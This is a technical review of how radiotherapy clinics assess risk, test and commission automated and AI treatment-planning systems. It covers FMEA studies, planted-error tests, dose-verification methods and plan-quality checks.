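The Radiation Planning Assistant has had more published risk analysis than any other automated planner. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) examined an early version that planned cervical cancer treatment with four fixed beams shaped around the pelvic bones. The team divided the work into 30 steps and found 68 possible faults with 113 causes. They scored the risks with and without extra checks. The table gives some of the highest scores.

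| Fault | Cause | Without extra checks | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong treatment centre | Software mistakes other markers on the skin for the right ones | 504 | 315 |
| Badly placed beam edges | Algorithm error | 420 | 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan thoroughly | Human error | 300 | 300 |
| Scan cuts off part of the body | Human error, or a large patient | 280 | 240 |
| Prescription left at the default by mistake | Human error | 252 | 252 |

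Some of the extra checks used a second, independent algorithm to repeat steps such as finding the treatment centre and flag any disagreement. Others compared the plan's parameters with the expected values, and a set of prompts guided staff through what they had to inspect by eye. With these checks, the average score fell from 91 to 68, and the number of faults scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. Kisling and colleagues estimated these reductions by assuming that a very effective check would miss 20% of the faults that had previously gone undetected, a moderately effective one 50% and a somewhat effective one 80%.

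That version matched each patient to a library of scans and used no deep learning. Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, analysed the system's wider workflow, including its AI. They listed 290 faults, 164 that also occur in manual planning and 126 that were new. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group concerned editing, reviewing and uploading outlines. The ten highest-scoring faults came from automation bias, operator mistakes and software errors. The team acted on the 21 faults that scored above 125, mainly by removing unnecessary data entry and improving training on how to review results. The highest score fell from 486 to 288.

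In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), another team from MD Anderson, asked four language models to find risks the experts had missed. Of the 190 suggestions, 79 were new and usable. The experts scored only three of these above 125, and all three concerned responsibility for checks. Staff might skip a check because they assume the software has done it (360) or that a colleague is doing it (256), or because they have never decided who should check the outlines (192). Two groups of users in South Africa thought these risks plausible, though they had rules to prevent them. The language models were not useful for ranking the risks, as their scores averaged about three times the experts' (110 against 36).

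Automation can also make existing faults less risky. *Using FMEA to Evaluate the Changes in Patient Risk* (O'Grady, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) compared manual breast planning at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York with the hospital's own automated version. Automation added nine faults to the original 20, all with low risk scores, but made 18 of the 20 less risky. The scores for the three worst manual faults fell from 166 to 14, 166 to 71 and 139 to 24. The hospital was scoring software it had built and wanted to use, so the results may somewhat overstate the improvement.

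The top-ten lists that Kisling and Nair published leave out plans that meet every limit but give an organ more dose than necessary. Such plans were common in the prostate trial that Moore and colleagues analysed, but FMEA suits events that either happen or don't, such as a wrong prescription, and plan quality is a matter of degree. A clinic should add this fault to the list by hand and score it as hard to detect, since a reviewer who sees only one plan has little to compare it with.

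### How far to trust the scores

In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario score 63 faults. Even after discussion, the physicists agreed less on detectability, the score that a new check is supposed to change, than on severity or occurrence, partly because their clinics use different equipment and procedures. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing risk priority numbers between hospitals. A clinic that uses another's list of faults still has to score them itself.

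Multiplying the scores also hides differences. A potentially fatal fault that is rare and hard to spot scores 90 (10 × 1 × 9), and a frequent nuisance can score the same (3 × 6 × 5). The car industry has replaced multiplication with a look-up table that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. When Rangel and colleagues applied it, seven faults needed attention, compared with 30 under the traditional rules, which pick out the highest-scoring quarter of faults and any with a severity of 8 or more. The shorter list is easier to work through, but it left out several rare, serious faults, such as planning software that fails to recalculate the machine's output after someone changes the prescription.

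Occurrence scores for new software are mostly guesses. Kisling and colleagues had about 500 test scans, more than most clinics will ever have, and most of the faults they listed never appeared in those scans. They gave several software errors the lowest occurrence score, which means about one case in 10,000, but 500 cases without a failure only rule out rates above about 0.6%. The low scores therefore rest on the team's knowledge of the algorithms, which a clinic that has bought a closed product doesn't have.

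The remedy is to score the risks again once the clinic has some experience. In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (2024), Wegener, Käthner and colleagues at the university hospital in Würzburg recorded every irregularity in the first year of an AI-driven system that replans treatment at each session. They used the records to revisit the risk analysis they had made before starting.

This work takes time. Nealon's team held twenty 90-minute meetings, so each member spent 30 hours in meetings alone. Small departments have still managed it. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (Schuller, Burns and colleagues, 2017) describes weekly sessions at a community clinic in Colorado, led by a staff member who had taken a course in the method. The team applied the method to focused brain treatments and found 409 faults, 106 of them high-risk by their own criteria. A clinic with less time could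 start from a published list of faults. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit* (2026) describes a toolkit, still a prototype, that has a searchable database of faults from many earlier studies and a language-model assistant.

### Testing the barriers with planted errors

The most common barriers against error in the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed were new procedures (62% of studies), additional checks (54%) and training (44%). These mostly add work and depend on people's attention. Removing the opportunity for error is usually better, but often only the vendor can do it.

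A clinic can test any barrier by planting errors and counting how many get through. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) did this with the Radiation Planning Assistant in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, telling participants only that they were testing how easy the system was to use. Two of four trainee oncologists overlooked a wrong choice of lymph-node regions on the request form. The developers rearranged the form, and five new trainees caught every planted error. Four of five radiation therapists stopped all the flawed scans. The fifth named the flaws aloud but got distracted and approved the scans. In the final round of the outline review, none of the physicists noticed that ten slices were missing from a target. The developers stopped counting that review as a safeguard and relied instead on the oncologist's review of the finished plan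 to catch such errors.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested the ordinary physics review by making 20 automated prostate plans, some with a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy or a safety margin of 3 mm where the protocol required 4 to 6 mm. Five physicists at MD Anderson reviewed the plans and caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, with no false alarms about the right ones. Two never looked at the margins. The other three caught every wrong margin but also objected to 37% to 87% of the correct ones.

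Adding the margin to the structure's name didn't help, nor did adding a reference outline. A plan made with the wrong margin still looked fine because it covered the target the software had been given. But on the target the protocol required, the dose reaching 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the 57 Gy minimum.

Clinics can use these results to correct a risk analysis. If reviewers miss a fifth of wrong prescriptions, the detectability score in the example above should be 9 on TG-100's scale, which raises the risk priority number from 144 to 216. The figure is rough because it comes from five physicists at one hospital and a handful of errors, but it's a better basis than a guess. When they wrote, Court and colleagues were changing the software to give each institution its own default margins and to warn users who depart from them, but neither change had been tested.

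### Choosing the test patients

A test set needs two parts, and their results should stay separate. The first consists of recent patients who fall within the permitted use, taken consecutively or drawn at random so that nobody can leave out difficult cases. Only this part can give an estimate of how often the system will fail in routine work. It should cover each machine, scanner and prescription the clinic intends to use.

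The other part consists of deliberately difficult cases, which the clinic can base on the list of faults, such as a patient too large for the scan's field of view, extra wires or markers on the skin, a metal hip, or a target that runs into the bowel or rectum. Some cases should lie just outside the permitted use, to show whether the software refuses them, warns the user or produces a plan without warning. Court and colleagues took ten of their prostate cases from a public collection of unusual anatomy. Using such a collection saves a clinic from searching its own archive. In a talk summarised in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna recommends testing how a model behaves as conditions vary, not only its average performance.

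The clinic then compares each automated plan with the one it delivered, on the dose measures its physicians use. The physicians should also review both plans blind, in random order and with neutral names, to catch differences the measures miss. They should say whether each plan is acceptable as is and which they would choose.

Small reviews rarely settle which kind of plan is better. If there are no ties, reviewers must prefer one kind in at least 15 of 20 pairs, or 39 of 60, for the result to be statistically significant (p < 0.05).

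### How little a clean test proves

Suppose that the system plans $n$ random patients without a failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 2% |
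|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 33% |
| 60 | 5% | 70% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8% |

A system that passes all 20 test cases could therefore still fail one patient in seven. One failure in 60 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5% to 7.7%. The same arithmetic applies to tests of people, so the five trainees who caught all ten planted errors could still, as a group, be missing a quarter of such errors.

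The limits hold only if the test patients resemble future ones and reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures, 60 apparently clean cases are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The limits are also higher for individual disease sites. With 60 cases spread evenly over three sites, each site has only 20 cases and a limit of 14%, unless there is good reason to think that the system fails equally often at all three.

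Few clinics can review 300 plans before they start. At ten minutes a plan, that would take an oncologist 50 hours, and a clinic might not see 300 patients with a rare type of cancer in a decade. Testing before first use is good for finding common faults and barriers that don't work, but it can't show that a serious fault is rare enough to ignore. The clinic therefore still needs checks on every patient's plan.

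An easy way to collect more cases is to run the system in shadow mode, as Heilemann also recommends. The software produces a plan for each new patient, but staff treat the patient with their usual plan and compare the two. ARCHERY worked similarly. A department that sees four suitable patients a week would reach 60 in about four months, without choosing which cases to include.

### End-to-end tests with a phantom

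An end-to-end test sends a phantom through every step a patient would go through. *Flattening filter‐free accelerators*, an AAPM work group's report on a type of treatment beam, lists the steps: scan the phantom, transfer the images to the planning system, make a clinical plan, transfer it to the system that controls treatment, and deliver it. Detectors in the phantom then measure the dose. The test can reveal faults that don't appear in any single component, such as a beam setting lost in transfer.

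An AI planning model trained on people may produce an odd plan, or no plan at all, for a plastic phantom with three simplified organs. The clinic should therefore also take a range of AI plans made for real patients, deliver them to a phantom, and compare the measured dose with the dose recalculated for the phantom. This matters because the software may tend to use more intricate beam shapes than the clinic's planners do. The planning system's dose calculation needs its own tests under separate rules.

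*Evolving practice in global healthcare* describes how a clinic with few resources commissioned VMAT, the rotating technique, with help from a consultant by email and social media. The staff measured 20 plans for several disease sites. Fifteen passed a test that required more than 90% of points to agree within 2% in dose or 2 mm in position. For routine use, the clinic adopted a looser tolerance of 3% and 3 mm. That may have been reasonable, but it shows why a clinic should write down its limits, and its reasons for them, before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to choose limits the system has already met.

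### Adapting the system to local practice

A first test will often show plans that are safe but don't match what the clinic wants. For example, they may spare the bladder more and the rectum less than the clinic would. The clinic can change the priorities that steer the optimiser, where the product allows it, or ask the vendor to retrain the model on local plans. Changing priorities is quicker and easier to undo. Retraining needs many good local plans and can build the clinic's poor planning habits into the model.

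After either change, the clinic needs to test the system on patients it didn't use for tuning. If a physicist adjusts the settings until 20 cases look good, those cases no longer show how well the system will do on new ones. The clinic can tune on one group, freeze the settings and run the acceptance test once on another. Before making either change, it should also consider whether the local habit is worth keeping. If the automated plan spares the rectum better without making anything else worse, the clinic should probably change its habit and keep the model.

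### Acceptance limits and approval

Some faults should fail the system the first time they occur, however good its average results are. These include a wrong prescription, a wrong treatment centre, and a plan produced without warning for a patient outside the permitted use. Plan quality needs limits that allow for ordinary variation. For the invented prostate use above, a clinic might require the system's plan to meet the mandatory dose limits whenever the delivered plan did. It might also allow the mean dose to the rectum to be more than 1 Gy above the delivered plan's in at most one case in ten. These figures are examples, and a clinic whose own plans are weak should require the system to do better than those plans.

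The approval should record the software and model versions, the settings, the permitted use, the test results and any unresolved faults. It should also name who reviews the outlines, who reviews the plan and who can suspend the system, because the three worst faults in the 2026 analysis all came from leaving these roles unclear. A department can also approve the system only in part. For example, it might accept the system for the prostate but not for the head and neck, and require a second plan made by hand for the first ten patients. An upgrade needs a new approval decision, because the existing approval covers only the version that the clinic tested.

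### What professional bodies ask for

The AAPM and the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) published the main guideline on AI in this field, *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024). Its 19 statements, each marked as recommended or highly recommended, cover planning, outlining, outcome prediction, the training and testing of models, updates and ethics. A later review, *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy*, highlights the guideline's emphasis on transparency, standard reporting and making models available for others to verify. These recommendations apply mainly to people who develop and publish models. A hospital that buys a finished product can use them to judge the vendor's evidence, but it must still choose its own test patients and pass marks.

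*AAPM Task Group Report 332* (Smith, Blasi and colleagues, 2025) advises physicists on validating closed systems, whose inner workings the vendor does not disclose, and names machine learning in planning software as a common example. The physicist has to establish which parts of the system are unknown and whether the vendor's tests are independent of what they test. If a vendor's tool checks a plan with the same model that made it, the check will repeat the model's mistakes. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b* already sets a similar rule for treatment machines, requiring physicists to verify the vendor's test tools independently before relying on them.

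The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) has set up a task force to write practical recommendations on evaluating, commissioning and monitoring AI, and to discuss transparency with vendors. In the spring 2026 issue of the society's magazine, ASTROnews, the task force's two chairs concede that small and mid-sized practices often can't validate every claim a vendor makes. They want vendors to be clearer about training, limitations, updates and performance. The task force had not yet published its white paper.

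No successor to the joint guideline seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2026), has published a guide for medical physicists that concentrates on AI that works from images. It covers every stage from deciding whether a clinic needs a system to taking it out of service. *AID-RT*, which grew out of an ESTRO workshop, offers a standard form, or model card, for describing a radiotherapy model and the data used to develop it. Before signing a contract, a clinic could ask every bidder to fill one in. If the form showed, for instance, that the data included no patients with hip replacements, the clinic could exclude such patients or test the model on them separately.

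### Shared test sets for small clinics

Much of this work is the same everywhere, so clinics could share it. Physicists at two American centres did this for dose calculation in *Implementation of the validation testing in MPPG 5.a*, turning an AAPM guideline into ready-made treatment fields, measurement sequences, a spreadsheet and a free analysis program that others can use. Automation can make commissioning safer as well as quicker. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a comparison by Wexler and colleagues in which scripts, preloaded beam data and digital phantoms reduced the risks of commissioning a planning system.

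A comparable set for AI planning would contain scans, approved outlines and prescriptions for a few hundred patients, including difficult cases. It would also include reference plans that show what is achievable, a program that scores the results, and some cases with deliberate errors to test the reviewers. The public collections OpenKBP and GDP-HMM supply part of this, but their makers designed them for comparing algorithms.

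Clinics could pool their results to get a larger sample. If fifteen clinics each ran 20 different cases through the same version of a product with the same settings and found no failures, they would have 300 clean cases between them. That would put the upper limit on the rate of faults in the product itself at about 1%. For faults that depend on one clinic's scanner, outlines or staff, each clinic would still have only its own 20 cases and an upper limit of 14%. It therefore makes sense for clinics to share the search for rare product faults and unusual anatomy, and to focus their local testing on recent patients, data transfer and the phantom.

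Public test cases lose their value if vendors train on them, deliberately or not. A neutral body, such as a trials group or a professional society, could keep some of the cases secret and test each new version of the software on them. Vendors would have to allow this, and hospitals can insist on it when they buy. Somebody would also have to pay to keep the cases up to date, because prescriptions and techniques change, and a reference plan that was excellent in 2020 may be average now.

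## Checking the dose calculation, the delivery and the plan data

Clinics check every radiotherapy plan before treatment, whether a planner or software made it. Most of these checks are older than AI planning, and a clinic that adopts AI can keep them. They show whether the plan matches the patient's record, whether the software calculated the dose correctly and whether the machine can deliver the plan.

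### Comparing the plan with the record

The AAPM's minimum standard for these checks is *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021). Before the first session, a physicist should confirm the patient's identity, the scan, the dose, the number of sessions and the isocentre, and that the beam settings reached the treatment system intact. About a third of the errors in one American incident database arose during planning and the review before treatment.

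Software can do much of this checking because many items have a definite answer, such as whether the physician has approved the prescription. It can also search outlines for stray fragments or gaps between slices, so it might have caught the ten missing target slices that the physicists overlooked in Nealon and colleagues' test. It can't reliably judge whether an outline follows the organ, or whether the treatment centre in the plan matches the marks on the patient's skin. Xia and colleagues cite a report in which 15% of incidents involved a wrong centre.

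These programs take little effort to run, but a physicist has to validate them first because a fault in the program would affect every plan. The guideline recommends them based on expert consensus, so a clinic that wants to know what share of errors they catch will need to run its own test on plans with deliberate errors.

### A second dose calculation

The planning system calculates the dose distribution in a plan, and the clinic must test that calculation when it installs the system. Geurts, Jacqmin and colleagues (2022), in *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 5.b*, estimate that preparing a single X-ray energy takes two to four weeks, at 12 to 16 hours of physicists' work a day. The clinic doesn't have to repeat all of this work for an AI planner that leaves the final dose calculation to the existing system. However, the guideline says that new planning techniques may need further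 validation, and it doesn't cover the optimiser.

No set of tests covers every patient, so clinics also recalculate individual plans with a second program. *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations* dates the practice to the 1950s. Early versions checked the machine's radiation output, counted in monitor units, against the dose at a single point. Current programs recalculate the dose throughout the patient's scan, often with a different algorithm, and compare the result with the original calculation. Under guideline 11.a, the difference should be less than 5%.

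A second dose calculation can reveal faulty beam data, a wrong tissue density or a software error. It is done without the treatment machine, so it takes no machine time but can't reveal delivery errors. The two programs may also share a mistake. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* points out that both generally need the same beam measurements, so an error in those measurements can affect both calculations.

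### Measuring the plan on the machine

When staff deliver a plan to a phantom, simply subtracting the calculated dose from the measured one would be misleading. At the edge of the target the dose falls so steeply that a harmless shift of a millimetre produces a large difference at any fixed point. Most clinics therefore use the gamma index, which allows for small errors in both dose and position. For a measured point $m$,

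$$\gamma(m) = \min_{c}\sqrt{\frac{r(m,c)^2}{\Delta d^2} + \frac{(D_c - D_m)^2}{\Delta D^2}}$$

Here $c$ runs over the points of the calculated distribution, $r(m,c)$ is the distance between points $m$ and $c$, and $D_m$ and $D_c$ are their doses. $\Delta d$ and $\Delta D$ are the tolerances for distance and dose. A point passes if its gamma is 1 or less.

Miften, Olch and colleagues (2018), in *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA*, recommend tolerances of 2 mm and 3% (usually of the maximum dose), excluding regions that receive less than 10% of that dose. At least 95% of points should pass, and if fewer do, the physicist should look for a cause. If fewer than 90% pass, the clinic should not use the plan unless the failures are in places where they don't matter clinically.

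Suppose the maximum dose in a session is 2 Gy, so the dose tolerance is 0.06 Gy. At a point on the edge of the target, the detector reads 1.60 Gy and the calculated dose is 1.50 Gy. On dose alone the point fails, because 0.10/0.06 is 1.67. But 1 mm closer to the tumour, the calculated dose is 1.58 Gy, which gives

$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.02}{0.06}\right)^2} \approx 0.60$$

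Gamma is the smallest such value, so it is at most 0.60 and the point passes. In the middle of the target, where the dose barely changes with position, the same 0.10 Gy difference would give a gamma of about 1.67 and the point would fail.

The pass rate doesn't show where the failures are. A plan can score 96% with all its failing points along the spinal cord, so Miften and colleagues advise physicists to look at the map too. The rate also depends on the equipment. In *Implementing log file‐based patient‐specific QA for VMAT plans*, the local action limit for a stricter test of 2% and 2 mm was 79% for one measuring system and 91% for another, so a score of 85% would require action only on the second.

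Measuring a plan's dose in a phantom can catch a damaged data transfer, a collimator leaf in the wrong place or a beam that the planning system models badly. It takes machine time and a physicist's time for every plan. The phantom is usually a uniform block, so the test can't reveal errors in the outlines of the tumour and organs, in the patient's position or in how the software calculated dose in the lungs or bones.

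### Which faults the two methods find

Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, tested both methods on 30 head-and-neck plans and 30 versions with planted errors. The errors included wrong tissue densities, the wrong beam energy and subtle faults in the beam model. Each error changed at least one important dose by 2% or more.

| Method | Faulty plans missed | Correct plans flagged |
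|---|---|---|
| Second calculation, comparing target doses | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Second calculation, gamma index | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phantom measurement, gamma index | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The four faults missed in the first row were all subtle errors in the beam model. The phantom measurement also missed some of these, and it especially missed density errors. In one plan with a density error, the phantom pass rate was 91.9%, just above the limit, but the second calculation found a difference of 46% in the near-minimum dose to a target. Some of the density errors came from a quirk of the planning system that the second program doesn't account for, so another pair of programs might not have shown a difference. Wegener and colleagues also chose their limits using the same 60 plans, which makes all three results look better than they should. They left out machine faults, which only a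 measurement could have found.

The false alarms would be a burden. In a clinic with 500 plans a year, of which five are faulty, the settings in the first row would flag about 153 plans, including four of the five faulty ones. The clinic could loosen the limits, although it would then miss more faults, or it could follow up each flagged plan with a different kind of check.

*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019) compared two plan checks against an outside test. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), an American body that audits clinics, had clinics plan and irradiate a head-and-neck phantom. In 339 such tests, IROC's recalculation of the clinic's plan was 12 times as sensitive as the clinic's own measurement in detecting a failure. In an earlier talk on nearly the same data, Stephen Kry put the detection rates at 72% and 6%. Only 18 of the 337 phantoms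 in the talk had failed, so recalculation detected 13 failures and measurement detected one.

Such a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison favored recalculation. According to Geurts and colleagues, many of the failures came from how clinics had set up their planning systems, and IROC recalculated the plans with its own beam models. A clinic whose second program uses the same beam data as its planning system will probably find fewer of these failures. Neither method was good at finding moderate errors.

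Measurement has also done badly in other tests. Barnes (2025), in *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA*, cites an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which 17 centres measured 12 versions of a spinal plan, some with planted errors. Seven of the centres passed versions that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%, and this happened 17 times in total. But Barnes also cites work by Dunn and colleagues that found measurement could detect clinically relevant errors if the limits were right, so the problem is probably partly how clinics set those limits.

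### Log files

During delivery, the treatment machine repeatedly records its leaf positions, angles and radiation output. Software can compare this log with the plan or calculate the dose from it. These checks show whether the right plan reached the machine intact and, within the accuracy of the machine's own sensors, whether the machine followed it. If a leaf sensor is out by 2 mm, the log may show the leaf in its planned position when it is actually 2 mm away. Barnes therefore regards logs as useful for checking data transfer but warns against relying on them to test the machine.

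Log checks need no phantom, and a clinic could use them at every session once the software is running. The machine produces a log only when it delivers the plan, so the clinic must either deliver the plan once without the patient or accept that the first result will come after the first session.

*Patient‐specific quality assurance at the Heidelberg Ion Beam Therapy Center* cites estimates by Robertson and colleagues that log checks reduce the overall risk by 39%, measurement by 32%, a second calculation by 7%, and log checks and a second calculation together by 45%. This ranking is nearly the opposite of IROC's, probably because the phantom failures were mostly calculation errors, while Robertson and colleagues considered the whole workflow. For a clinic that can run only two checks, a second calculation and log checks are a sensible pair, provided the clinic tests the machine's leaves and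 output separately.

### Do AI plans ask more of the machine?

An optimiser can often spare an organ better by using many small, irregular beam openings, but the dose through these is harder to deliver and calculate accurately. A collimator leaf that is 1 mm out of position changes the width of a 50 mm opening by 2%, but that of a 10 mm opening by 10%. Geurts and colleagues report that planning systems overestimate the output of a 2 cm square opening formed by the leaves by about 3% on average. If an AI planner used many more small openings than the clinic's planners do, its plans could be less accurate even if the dose calculation had passed every test on the clinic's usual plans.

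Clinics can limit plan complexity, for instance by capping the monitor units per gray or scoring how small and irregular the beam openings are. Software computes these figures almost instantly, and clinics can use them to pick out plans that need measuring. However, many complex plans are accurate, and the figures don't detect a wrong prescription, which even a simple plan can have.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that AI plans are generally more complex than manual ones. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, automated plans needed 8.5% fewer monitor units than manual plans. The same paper cites earlier work in which knowledge-based lung plans needed 24% more. *A virtual physicist framework integrating dose prediction and large language models* found that ten plans made with a predicted dose and a language model were about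 as complex as manual plans, but more complex than plans from two other automatic methods.

Results for other automated planners are also reassuring, though some of the comparisons are weak. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer*, automated plans had higher gamma pass rates than manual ones, with no significant change in monitor units. All ten plans measured for *A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate VMAT planning* had pass rates of at least 99.8%. *A retrospective study of automatic progressive optimization for lung cancer radiotherapy plans* reports that automated plans were simpler than manual ones, but the manual plans came from older software and other machines. Some studies can't show how accurately automated plans are delivered because nobody delivered them. *Optimization of Automated Radiotherapy Planning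 for Head and Neck Cancers*, for example, had to use monitor units as a stand-in for complexity.

The low risk makes sense for systems that pass their goals to an ordinary optimiser, because the optimiser keeps the settings within the machine's limits. A clinic should still compare plan complexity on its own patients, since the 24% increase shows that the effect depends on the product and its setup.

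### Measuring fewer plans

Many clinics no longer measure every plan. Tran, Larouche and colleagues (2026, *COMP Report*) surveyed Canadian radiotherapy centres in 2024, and 45 of 50 responded. Of these, 24 had reduced how often they checked plans by measurement or log file, and 21 still checked every plan. In a recent British survey that Barnes cites, centres measured between 1% and 100% of their plans, and most measured relatively few.

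In Canada, 79% of the centres that had cut back on measurements gave as their reason that they had made enough of them without finding a failure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a measurement finds only 6% of bad plans, as in Kry's data, 300 clean results in a row are still compatible with about one bad plan in six. Only a third of the centres that had cut back had independent audits or end-to-end tests, which are better at finding a systematic error. Because the measurements are so insensitive, dropping many of them probably loses little, as long as something better replaces them.

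Barnes argues that a good second calculation, thorough machine tests and checks on data transfer can make it unnecessary to measure each plan. The review is one physicist's reading of the literature, but there is also a practical argument for this approach, because staff who replan a patient already on the treatment couch cannot measure the new plan first.

Introducing an AI planner is a reason to measure more plans for a while. Of the British centres, 49% measure plans after introducing a new technique or changing the planning process, 21% measure complex plans, and 30% measure a random sample. A clinic starting with AI could combine these rules by measuring the first few dozen plans for each tumour site, then only the complex ones and a random sample, and repeating the process after a software upgrade.

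### Deep-learning dose engines

A conventional dose calculation can be too slow when the patient is waiting, but a neural network can learn to approximate it. In *Feasibility of a General-Purpose Deep Learning Dose Engine*, Zhao, Tam and colleagues (2026) trained one on 3,600 plans for 120 patients at MD Anderson. For each beam shape, the network takes the CT scan and the outline of the beam's opening projected through the body, and returns the dose per monitor unit. Adding up the doses from all the shapes gives the plan's total dose.

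The researchers tested the network on 60 plans, ten for each of six parts of the body. On average, 98.9% of points agreed with the planning system within 3% and 2 mm, but only 91.6% agreed within 2% and 1 mm. The largest errors were near the skin and surgical clips in breast plans, and where tumour meets lung. The network was trained on only one beam energy, and the test plans came from MD Anderson and its own Radiation Planning Assistant.

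The test compared the network's dose with the planning system's dose and used no measurements. It therefore shows that the network can reproduce the planning system, but a second calculation is meant to find that system's errors. If the planning system overestimates the output of small openings by 3%, a network trained on its results will learn the same error. The network also received any tissue densities that staff had entered by hand, so it would repeat mistakes in them. It could still expose a one-off fault, such as a plan calculated for the wrong beam energy, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on faulty plans.

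They suggest using the engine both inside an AI planner and as an independent check. It should not do both jobs for the same plan. An optimiser that relies on the network will tend to favour settings for which the network's estimate is too favourable, and the same network would then repeat that estimate when checking the plan. Two separately trained networks are safer only if they fail on different patients. If each is wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for about one patient in 10,000, but if both fail on the same unusual anatomy, both will be wrong for one in 100. A conventional algorithm with separately measured beam data is a better check. Where time is short, a clinic could use the network first and run the slower calculation after the session.

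### An accurate plan that is still poor

Suppose an AI system plans a head-and-neck treatment that gives one parotid gland a mean dose of 30 Gy, when 22 Gy was achievable while treating the tumour equally well. The clinic's limit for the gland is 30 Gy. The plan has the right patient, prescription and beams, so the data comparison finds no errors. The second program calculates 29.7 Gy, a difference of 1%. On the phantom, 98% of points pass, and the log shows every leaf in its planned position.

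All of these results are correct, because the machine will deliver 30 Gy. None of the checks involves the 22 Gy figure. Tightening their limits wouldn't help, since even a perfect measurement would only confirm the 30 Gy. The better plan might even score slightly lower on the phantom if it needed smaller openings to spare the gland.

The professional guidelines have the same gap. Guideline 11.a includes a check that the plan's quality is reasonable, but Xia and colleagues say it doesn't explain how to achieve the best plan. They leave responsibility for quality with the oncologist.

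## Checking whether a better plan was achievable

To catch a plan that gives a parotid gland 30 Gy when 22 Gy was possible, a clinic needs to estimate the achievable dose. It can base the estimate on the patient's anatomy, earlier patients' plans or a predicted dose for the whole treated region. The plan-quality check then compares the plan with the estimate and flags any organ whose dose is too far above it.

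### Fixed limits and scorecards

Most departments already use a scorecard, a list of dose goals that shows whether a plan meets each one. Software can fill it in almost instantly and flag any plan that breaks a limit. But the limits mostly come from research on severe side effects, and they are the same for every patient.

Suppose the limit for the mean parotid dose is 30 Gy. One patient's gland lies clear of the tumour and could receive 22 Gy. Another patient's gland partly overlaps the target, and no plan could bring its mean dose below 34 Gy. The scorecard passes a 30 Gy plan for the first patient and fails the best possible plan for the second. A stricter limit would catch the first plan but also fail the best possible plans for more patients with difficult anatomy.

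### Estimates from the patient's anatomy

A planner can't spare the part of an organ that lies inside the target, and the rest is easier to spare the farther away it is. The overlap volume histogram describes this with one curve per organ:

$$\text{OVH}(r) = \frac{\text{volume of the organ within distance } r \text{ of the target}}{\text{total volume of the organ}}$$

If 10% of one man's rectum lies within 5 mm of the target, compared with 25% of another's, and the first man's percentage is also lower at other distances, his rectum should get the lower dose. If it doesn't, his plan should be rechecked. A statistical model trained on a few good plans can predict doses from the percentages at different distances. Vaniqui, Canters and colleagues (2020) used 22 such plans in *Treatment plan quality assessment for radiotherapy of rectal cancer patients*.

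Wang, Heijmen and Petit (*Prospective clinical validation of independent DVH prediction for plan QA*, 2017) also trained their model on 22 plans, then checked automated prostate plans for 50 new patients. They replanned 13 outliers and got moderate improvements, although the share of the rectum receiving 75 Gy rose slightly. Janssen, Kusters and colleagues (*Independent knowledge-based treatment planning QA to audit Pinnacle autoplanning*, 2019) checked automated prostate plans for 229 patients at two Dutch hospitals. Plans for 8% of patients at one hospital and 25% at the other had a dose more than 3 Gy, or a volume more than 3 percentage points, above the prediction. The researchers could improve all of these plans without worsening the other dose measures.

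That result shows that the flagged plans could be improved, but the researchers replanned only those, so the plans that passed may have had room for improvement too. When Moore and colleagues replanned cases from the prostate trial, even the ten that had looked best improved.

PlanIQ, a program from Sun Nuclear, needs no past plans. It starts from an ideal dose in which the whole target receives the prescription and the dose outside the target falls off more steeply than any real plan could achieve. It uses this dose to calculate a DVH for each organ, and the user moves a slider to choose how ambitious the estimate should be.

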